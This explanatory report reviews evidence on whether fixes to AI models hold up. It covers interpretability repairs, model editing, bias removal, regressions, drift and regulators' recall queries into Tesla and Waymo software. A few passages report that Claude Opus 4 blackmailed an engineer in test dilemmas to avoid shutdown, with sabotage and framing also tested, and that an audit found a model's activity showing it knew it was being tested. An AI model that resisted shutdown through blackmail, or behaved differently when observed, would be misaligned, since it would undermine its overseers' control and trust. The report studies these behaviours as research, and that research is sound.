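| Steering, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
| Steering, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The random controls show the effect of disturbing the model without using what researchers have learned about it. The concept bottleneck clearly failed this comparison. On the physician-written cases, the best result with the hazard concepts came from setting each one near the top of the range it had in correctly flagged cases, and even that lost more detections than it gained. Switching the same concepts off did almost as well, which would be surprising if they drove detection. Switching off random concepts corrected more misses than either.

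The evidence for a real effect is strongest for steering. At strength 5, the steered model caught a net 10 more hazards than the original, while steering in a random direction corrected 3 misses and lost 9 hazards that the original had caught. At strength 10, the net gain was 15, so the steered model flagged 80 of the 144 hazards. It still missed 60 of the 79 that the original had missed, as well as 4 that the original had caught.

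### Did the model really know?

In their abstract, Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behavior, which they calculated by subtracting the model's sensitivity (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). But the two metrics measure different things. Sensitivity depends on the threshold between urgent and routine and doesn't account for false alarms, while AUROC measures how well the probe separates hazards from harmless cases across all thresholds.

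Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly (96%), and Qwen's replies were right on 281 (70%), a gap of 26 points. The probe's sensitivity was at least 90%, because even if all 15 of its errors were missed hazards, it flagged 129 of the 144. The original scoring therefore shows a large gap, though not the one reported in the abstract.

The original scoring was faulty, however, because Qwen often recommended urgent action in words that weren't on the list, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues refined the list, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 72.9%, or 105 of 144. About half of the 79 "missed hazards" had therefore been scoring errors. The remaining gap between Qwen's sensitivity and the probe's floor of 90% could be as small as 17 points. Some of that gap may also be scoring error, because 21 of the hazards concerned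 privacy, and a sensible reply to a privacy problem needn't contain any urgent medical phrase.

The source of the cases is also a problem. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, but 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that had learned only to tell the physician's prose from patients' could score everything by the physician as a hazard and everything else as harmless. It would have an AUROC of about 0.83 without using any medical information.

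Basu and colleagues report the model's replies separately for the two sources, but they give the probe's AUROC only for both sources combined. That overall figure, 0.982, still limits what the separate AUROCs could be. It means that the probe put roughly 670 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless case in the wrong order.

| Pairing | Number of pairs | Lowest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
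| Both physician-written | 8,976 | about 0.92 |
| Both real messages | 2,256 | about 0.70 |
| One of each | 25,632 | about 0.97 |

The last column assumes that all the wrongly ordered pairs fall in that row. Even then, the probe must have worked well on the physician's cases, whatever it had learned about prose style. It could have been mediocre on real messages, which are the ones a hospital would care about, and 12 real hazards are too few to measure its performance on them precisely.

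A probe at the first layer already had an AUROC of 0.96. At that point the model has done hardly any processing beyond looking up the words, so much of what the probe detects may be vocabulary. Unlike the model, the probe had also learned from the doctors' verdicts on hundreds of these cases. It could therefore have learned which words go with hazards even if the model had not worked out which patients were in danger.

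### Did the repairs get a fair trial?

Some of the methods probably performed worse than they could have. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features were active at a time, which is a lot for an autoencoder meant to be sparse. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but turning up the top 20 changed no output, even at double strength.

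Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. They may be right, but rebuilding a model's activity through a crude autoencoder would normally disturb at least a few replies, so a software fault could also be the cause. Either way, the result is weak evidence about what a well-trained autoencoder could do.

The four methods were also less varied than they sound. For "activation patching", the researchers averaged the activity for the hazards Qwen had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added the difference at layer 22, rather than copying activity from one case to another. For steering, they did the same at layer 23, so it isn't surprising that the two methods gave similar results.

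On the other hand, the steering result may overstate how well steering corrects errors. The researchers calculated the steering direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. Since about half the "misses" were differences in wording, the direction may partly capture the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider". A steered model that merely switched to a phrase on the list would count as corrected. This could bias the comparison between steered and unsteered replies, although Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring problem affected both equally.

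The researchers also generated the baseline replies with some randomness and the steered replies without it, so the results of a few cases could have changed for that reason alone. They ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. They also didn't report how many of the 256 harmless cases the steered model flagged. Without that number, a hospital couldn't tell whether steering had made the model better at finding emergencies or just more likely to call any case urgent.

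The study's largest omission is retraining, since all four methods left the models' weights unchanged. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this omission and suggest that training a model on hazards might succeed where steering failed, because it can change how the model turns its internal activity into a reply. Their title's claim that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors" is too broad, because they showed only that a few interventions on two small models left most of the recorded misses uncorrected.

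### A good detector can be a poor control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) supports a narrower version of the finding, that the direction that best detects a problem may have little influence over it. The paper describes tests on four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which tend to invent facts when asked about people or things that don't exist. A probe separated fake names from real ones perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction barely changed the models' behaviour and tended to make the fabrication worse.

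The reason seems to be that a mechanism that copies the prominent name into the answer overwhelms the signal that the name is unfamiliar. A different direction, associated with refusing to answer, did steer the models but detected fake names only weakly. An engineer who chose which direction to steer by how well it detected fake names would have chosen the wrong one.

A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. This makes sense, because a signal can affect the output only through the parts of the model that read it. In the triage case, the maker would need to trace what happens to the emergency signal after it rises, which is much harder than finding the signal.

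A probe may also detect something related to the error rather than the error itself. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe recognised almost perfectly when a model was working from corrupted context, such as an earlier wrong step. It didn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong, because a model can recover from a bad step or go wrong after a good one. When the researchers used the probe to trigger repairs, two methods, including asking the model again, corrected wrong answers and made right ones wrong at similar rates. Only one method, which generated alternatives and picked between them, never made a right answer wrong.

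It's unclear how large the gap between knowledge and action is in the strongest models. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which covers decisions about cancer treatment, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. This gap is much smaller than the one in the triage study, but it was measured from what the models wrote, not from their internal activity. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed to some action more readily, and the action was often wrong.

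A maker could start by finding out which errors steering might fix. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a way to do this for factual questions. The model answers each question six times, and the researchers separate the errors where at least one attempt was right from those where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The triage maker could likewise run every missed emergency six times. A small steering adjustment may be enough for messages the model flags on some attempts, but it looks much less promising for those the model never flags.

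### Knowing where a fact is stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a piece of information shows engineers where to change it. The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and first located facts by a kind of activation patching. Given the start of a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92%. When the researchers scrambled the landmark's name, the probability fell to 0.1%. They then restored the original activity a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back.

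Next they tested whether edits worked best in the layers where the tracing had found each fact. They used ROME, an editing method that rewrites a fact by altering the weights in one layer, and compared its success at different layers for 652 facts. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers were good places to edit whether or not the fact seemed to be there.

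Edits at the usual layer achieved on average 99% of the largest possible change in the probability of the new answer. So engineers could change the model's answer without knowing where the fact was stored, and knowing didn't help them. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the task, including one designed to match the tracing as closely as possible. Even in that variant, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing to choose a layer.

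The experiment is very different from fixing a triage system. The researchers replaced one known fact with a chosen false alternative, whereas the maker of a triage system has to change how a model handles a whole class of messages that nobody has seen yet. The experiment does show that an accurate account of a model's internals doesn't necessarily tell us how to fix it.

### Taking away what the model shouldn't use

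Internal explanations have a better record when the fault is that a model relies on information it should ignore. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues deliberately created such a fault by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using a training set in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier learned to rely largely on gender. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time overall and 24.4% of the time for the group it handled worst.

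The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that most affected the classifier's decisions. They read examples of each, judged 55 to be irrelevant to predicting profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women, and switched those off. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5% overall and to 76.0% for the group the classifier did worst on. The classifier's output matched a person's gender 54.0% of the time, close to chance, down from 87.4%.

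After further training on the original, biased data, accuracy on profession reached 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers used no balanced data in the repair and relied only on their understanding of the features, which is good evidence that the repair worked because of the explanation. They tried the same thing with individual neurons but gave up because they couldn't tell what most of the neurons meant.

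The model had only 70 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Qwen. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a related idea to models with up to 27 billion parameters. They asked the models to screen job applicants whose CVs differed only in names and other signs of race and gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

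Karvonen and Marks then found the directions in each model's activity that corresponded to race and gender. They moved the activity along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups, because setting it to zero made some models unable to give valid answers. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every setting and below 1 point in most. They had found the directions using artificial examples but tested the repair on real CVs, so it carried over to a different kind of text. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

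The repair had small side effects on average. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percent for two of the model families and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. The share of candidates accepted in previously unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. But these averages can hide regressions. The method also requires access to a model's internals. Karvonen and Marks found the same bias in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but an employer renting one of those models couldn't apply the repair.

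Stopping a model from using information is probably easier than making it use information properly. To remove a gender bias, engineers only have to block gender, and they can test whether they've succeeded by swapping the names on a CV. The maker of the triage system has to make the emergency signal affect the output in the right cases and not in others. That requires the rest of the model to respond sensibly to a signal it had learned to ignore.

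### When the training target is wrong

In the clearest case of an explanation leading to a repair, the researchers did not examine the model's internal activity. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Among patients with the same high risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker, averaging 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

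The researchers traced the bias to the label, the outcome the algorithm had learned to predict. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but had trained it to predict costs. Because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients and so ranked them as healthier.

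Anyone with the data could test this explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions in the same way but with different labels, and checked them on the third of the data they had held back. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total costs, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The version trained on chronic conditions was a little worse at finding the most expensive patients, which matters only if cost was the right thing to predict.

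The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable". This first attempt was incomplete, since an excess of 7,758 conditions remained, and the results came from historical data, before any hospital used the new version.

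The study also gives evidence on whether people will catch a model's errors. Doctors saw background information on patients above a certain score and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. Changing the label would have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors' judgement did.

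### Repair without an internal cause

The main alternative is to retrain the model to reduce a fault that tests can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents worked on 10 kinds of bad behaviour that already had public tests, including deception and flattery. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, trained a target model for about half an hour at a time and kept the methods that improved its scores.

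The agents' best methods significantly reduced all 10 faults while largely preserving the model's general ability. The improvement carried over to a held-out test, to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. The agents benefited greatly from having a good measure of each fault. The maker of a triage system would have a similar advantage with enough well-labelled emergencies, and might make more progress by retraining the system than by studying the neglected signal.

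The leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models' mechanisms fully, which has proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the root causes of bad behaviour.

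Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the text will miss more. AI systems have also been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks, that someone has to investigate. Anthropic already has a tool for such work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output didn't mention this.

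Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text can help detect and diagnose errors. According to Lindsey, they now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. If a company tells a regulator that it investigated an error with such tools, the regulator learns something about how seriously the company looked for the cause, but not whether it fixed the error.

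### Which explanations have led to repairs

The explanations that led to repairs identified something engineers could remove or replace, and made it obvious how to check the result. Obermeyer and colleagues could change the label and then count chronic conditions again. Karvonen and Marks could neutralise race and then compare otherwise identical CVs. Learning that a model has the right information but doesn't use it helps engineers much less, because they still don't know which of the many weights between that information and the output to change.

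The triage maker's investigation could turn up any of these. The maker might find that its annotators had marked messages as urgent only if a nurse rang back within the hour. They would then have labelled many emergencies on busy nights as routine, because nurses took longer to ring back. The maker could have doctors relabel the messages and retrain the model, and it would have good reason to expect an improvement.

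The maker might instead find that the model rates messages with spelling mistakes as less urgent. It could try to neutralise that feature, then check whether correcting the spelling still changes the ratings. If the maker has found only a signal that the model neglects, the best published result for that kind of repair is 19 corrections out of 79, on cases the researchers had also used to design it. The maker would probably do better to retrain the model on missed emergencies. If that worked, finding the signal might have contributed nothing to the repair.

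## Why do corrections that pass their first test fail later?

Suppose the maker of the triage model retrains it on missed emergencies, and the new version meets every acceptance criterion on the hospital's 1,000 held-out messages. The correction could still fail in four ways. It may work only on emergencies like the ones doctors reported. The retraining may have broken something the test didn't measure. The error may come back when the maker next updates the model. Or the patients and the hospital may change while the model stays the same.

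### The change covers only the reported cases

A model can often get its training examples right by learning something narrower than its makers intended. If every missed emergency in the new training data mentions chest pain, the triage model may learn to flag chest pain and keep missing strokes. Testing on held-out messages won't reveal this if they came from the same batch of complaints.

Anthropic had this problem with its Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the blackmail largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with software tools. They tried several corrections on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging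 research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI discussing its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

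The last two corrections look equally good on these scores. On a separate automated audit, which covered a much wider range of situations, the model trained on giving advice did better too, but training on similar dilemmas brought no improvement.

The same thing happened with a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

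Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model ethical reasoning as well as the right answers. The quality of that reasoning mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when they skipped the step of having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

Training on cases like the test also makes the test less useful. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder for them to detect without making it much rarer in general. To catch a narrow correction, a regulator would need cases that differ in kind from the reported ones, written by someone who hasn't seen the training data. For the triage model, these could include messages from another hospital, messages from relatives writing on a patient's behalf, and types of emergency that nobody has complained about.

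### Edited facts that don't carry over

Narrow coverage is also a problem when engineers edit a fact stored in a model. Suppose engineers edit a hospital's language model because it wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy. The model may then answer a direct question about the drug correctly but still omit it when a pregnant patient asks which of her medicines to stop.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how far editing one fact also updates a model's answers about related facts. If engineers change a model's answer about which football team Lionel Messi plays for, its answer about his league may need to change too. They tried three editing methods on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked, and only related questions that the model could answer before the edit.

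Average accuracy on the related questions was between 38% and 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, but did much worse when the question needed a further step of reasoning. In about three-quarters of the examined failures for ROME, the editing method that Hase and colleagues also used, the model gave a new wrong answer or a non-answer such as "unknown" rather than repeating its old answer.

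Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than ROME, by 29 percentage points on one model. The models tested are old and small, and accuracy rose with size, so today's models may do better.

### Tests that were too easy

Researchers had reported success rates of around 96% for editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, using questions that models had answered wrongly. When they tested the edited models in the way people use them, the average success rate on one model was 38.5%. Earlier tests had made the task easier in four ways.

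- They used the same question for the edit and the test, without the instructions that usually come before a question in real use.
- They fed the model the correct answer as it went along. If its first word was wrong, the test replaced it with the right one before asking for the next.
- They cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything wrong that came after it.
- They gave credit for partly correct answers.

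Feeding the model the right answer and cutting off its output inflated the test results most. Both require the tester to know the right answer in advance, but a patient asking a question doesn't know it. One edited model correctly gave the date of April Fools' Day as April 1st, but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". With another method, success fell from 100% to 20% when the researchers let the model finish its answers.

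A maker could make similar mistakes without meaning to mislead anyone. Basu and colleagues, for instance, tested their steering method on the same hazards they had used to design it. To catch these problems, a regulator could have someone run the complete system as the hospital does, with the usual instructions and full-length answers, and have doctors judge the results.

### The change breaks something else

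In the hypothetical hospital trial, the changed model fixed 27 cases but introduced errors in 51 others. Real corrections also cause regressions, often because the behaviour engineers want to remove and one they want to keep depend on some of the same model components.

Ma, Zou and colleagues studied two such behaviours in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user merely insists that it's wrong, so engineers train them to stand firm. But a model should change a wrong answer when the user provides evidence.

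On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B initially gave up about 91% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected about 80% of its wrong ones when shown a reference note. Training it to resist pressure cut the share of correct answers it gave up by 32.9 percentage points, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected by 53.7 points, so the model had become less likely to change its answers in general. Ma and colleagues found that the components behind yielding to pressure and accepting corrections overlapped substantially.

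A triage model could go wrong in the same way. If engineers train it not to downgrade an emergency just because the patient writes "it's probably nothing", it might also ignore a patient's statement that a doctor has already examined her and sent her home.

The trade-off between resisting pressure and using evidence can sometimes be avoided. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model on both behaviours together, its rate of giving in to pressure fell by 26.4 points, and it became slightly better at using evidence. But each of the four models they tested still had the trade-off on at least one of four sets of questions.

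Corrections for bias can also have such side effects. For *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran 160 experiments, applying four methods to ten small models to reduce bias about race, gender, religion or profession. Their score combined bias with the ability to recognise a sensible sentence, because a model that chose at random would otherwise look unbiased. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments, and scores for other kinds of bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks.

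Some of these results may not hold up, because none of the four methods involved full retraining and the test had only 78 examples about religion. Karvonen and Marks's repair to CV screening had much smaller side effects.

Even a general upgrade can introduce new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five model upgrades that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 that the old version had solved. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that in some updates more than 60% of cases got worse, partly because it counts even a slightly lower score on summarizing tasks as a regression. Its proposed method reduced such regressions while keeping most of the improvement.

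The maker would save a lot of work if it could predict which cases a change will break and check only those. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, but none worked for every task and upgrade. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This gave a clear overall gain in only one of the three examples they highlight, because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right.

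The maker therefore still has to compare the two versions case by case. The cases should include behaviour similar to what it corrected, where shared components are most likely to cause problems. For triage, the cases should include routine messages that sound alarming, as well as emergencies.

### The error comes back after an update

Engineers rarely make just one correction, and a later one can undo an earlier one. Yang and colleagues corrected 100 wrong answers in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches each time. The first batch's success rate was high initially but fell sharply as they added later batches. After 1,000 corrections, made one at a time, average success across the correction methods tested was about 10%. The models also kept only about 21% of their previous answers to unrelated questions.

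An error can also return after unrelated training. Much of the evidence comes from "unlearning", in which engineers train a model to forget something, such as private data, without rebuilding it from scratch. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, trained a model to forget facts about 10 invented authors until it stopped giving their names. They then trained it further on harmless data that didn't contain the answers, and it began giving the names again. With one of the three unlearning methods tested, it recovered the names completely.

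The likely reason is that the first round of training hid the information without erasing it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this could happen. Unlearning makes the model less likely to state a fact but may leave the knowledge in place. Ordinary training on something else can then make the model more likely to state the fact again.

The unlearned facts were much less likely to return when Yoon and colleagues reworded the examples in many different ways before the unlearning. It's unclear how far the results apply to a triage model, because its maker wants to change how it judges messages, not delete facts from it.

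A maker could test for this by giving a copy of the corrected model a typical update and checking whether the old error returns. The test needs a control because the extra training can itself put information into the model, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes a suitable control, a second model retrained without the unwanted data and given the same update. If the error appears in both models, the update probably caused it. If it appears only in the corrected model, the correction had probably only hidden it.

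Regulators should therefore treat a certificate stating that an error is gone as valid only until the next update, whatever that update is for. If the maker of the triage system retrains the model to handle repeat prescriptions better, it should rerun the emergency cases too, which takes little work once doctors have judged the messages. If the model inside the system comes from another company, the hospital may not know that it has been updated.

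### The conditions of use change

A model can get worse even if nobody updates it. Patients may change, or the hospital may buy new equipment or record information differently, but the model still applies what it learned from the old data.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's system for reading mammograms, which researchers first tested on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was only slightly lower.

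After a mammogram-reading AI system achieved excellent results on earlier cases, researchers ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases were different enough that the system needed a new threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. A hospital that had relied on the earlier results and kept the old threshold might have recalled too many healthy women or missed cancers.

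Conditions can also change without affecting the figures a maker reports. Suppose the changed triage model keeps its sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 86%, but the hospital opens a new emergency line, and most patients with urgent problems now ring that instead.

| Per 1,000 messages | Before the new line | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 100 | 20 |
| Emergencies flagged | 82 | 16 |
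| False alarms | 126 | 137 |
| Share of flagged messages that are emergencies | 39% | 10% |

Although neither sensitivity nor specificity has changed, nine out of ten urgent calls would now be unnecessary, and the nurses might stop taking the flags seriously.

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a similar problem in research models that predicted which patients would die in hospital after surgery. When the pandemic changed who was having operations, the AUROC of one type of model barely changed, but the trade-off between finding the patients who would die and avoiding false alarms became much worse. Only about 1% of patients died, so the models could do very well on the survivors and still be of little use for finding the patients who would die.

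To catch such changes, a hospital can run a corrected model silently on its own patients before relying on it, as the mammography researchers did, and then keep checking samples of recent cases. It should look at several measures. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* tracks six for an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide, including sensitivity and the share of flagged patients who were correctly flagged. It also analyzes the years before the pandemic separately to distinguish gradual drift from a sudden shock.

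### Corrections that held

Some corrections have done well on independent tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, compared with up to 96% for Opus 4. This is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained them on similar dilemmas, but better evidence for Opus 4.5 and later models, which never had that training.

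In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AIs behaving well. None of this material was about the test scenario, but blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

The improvements also lasted through further training. The researchers took four versions of a smaller model, some already trained on the documents, and put them all through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. The versions that started out better behaved remained so throughout. But this later training was also meant to make the model less harmful, so it was an easier test than training for an unrelated task.

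These are all Anthropic's own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't examine. Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic in December 2026, when Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

Varied training examples seem to help. Kutasov and colleagues improved results by mixing different kinds of text and situation, Yoon and colleagues by rewording their examples, and Ma and colleagues by including the behaviour they wanted to keep. The maker of the triage system could do all three by collecting messages about many kinds of emergency, in many patients' words, along with routine messages that sound alarming.

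## What happened when regulators checked whether an AI fix had worked?

The clearest public record of a regulator checking an AI fix comes from driving. If incidents continue after a vehicle recall, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can open a "recall query" to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. It opened one into Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 and another into Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a conclusion to either.

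These cases matter outside driving because both remedies were software updates, and a maker would usually repair a triage or credit model the same way. Outsiders could then count what happened on the road, because companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA and some school buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing vehicles. No similar system records the emergencies that a hospital has sorted as routine. A recall query also goes further than the effectiveness check in an FDA recall, which doesn't test the repair itself.

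### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA had spent years investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part.

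After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023. The stated cause was that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek reports that Tesla said in the recall notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. NHTSA lists the five parts of the remedy in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Change in the update |
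|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of whether Autopilot is steering | An optional setting that turns off the cruise control too when a driver accidentally overrides the steering |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls on other roads |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns |
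| Alerts are too easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

Most of these changes were closer to compensating controls than to corrections, because they were meant to make drivers watch for obstacles and didn't make the software better at avoiding them. The remedy suited the cause Tesla had given, but whether it would prevent crashes depended on how drivers responded to the alerts.

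The evidence that Tesla delivered the update is excellent. By January 2026 it had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). There is much less public evidence that the update worked. Nearly five months after the recall, NHTSA was still asking whether Tesla had calculated how well each change would address crashes.

NHTSA opened the recall query when it closed its original investigation. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the update installed. In nine, the car struck a vehicle, object or person ahead. Six involved a loss of grip, and in the other five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automated steering while the cruise control stayed on. The agency had seen all three types of crash before the recall.

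The agency also tested the cars at its own research centre. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. That is a poor result for a remedy that relied on warnings, although we can't infer from it how the update performed with a working camera.

One part of the remedy, a new steering setting, wasn't switched on in most of the cars that NHTSA would count as repaired. Owners who received the update in the field had to enable the setting in a menu, and NHTSA found that they could turn it off again while driving. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation, so cars updated at different times might not have had the same remedy.

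The update may have worked despite the 20 crashes, because two million cars cover a great many miles and there might have been 40 such crashes without it. To compare crash rates, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven with Autopilot on, monthly before the recall and weekly afterwards, with separate figures for cars with and without the update.

Even that comparison has problems. Owners who install an update late may drive differently from those who install it right away. Tesla had released other updates, outside the recall, to reduce skidding on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turning lanes. If those kinds of crashes became rarer, it would be hard to tell which update caused the drop. NHTSA asked Tesla how much it had expected each of the other updates to reduce crashes, how much each actually had, and why it had left them out of the recall.

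Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024, and it risked fines of up to $27,168 a day for each violation if it didn't respond. More than two years later, the public still doesn't know whether the remedy reduced the crash rate. Tesla has probably changed the software many times since, so a finding about the 2023 update might no longer apply to the cars on the road.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

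Waymo's explanation of its error was much more specific. In autumn 2025 one of its driverless cars came out of a side street in Atlanta and drove around a stopped school bus, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The error was therefore a regression,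 caused by an update meant to change something else.

Based on this explanation, Waymo changed the software so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It installed the new version on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December.

Waymo offered little public evidence that the fix worked. The recall report mentions "successful validation" but doesn't give a pass mark, test results or the number of bus encounters. Waymo also said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Many human drivers pass stopped buses illegally, so a car could meet that standard and still be dangerous.

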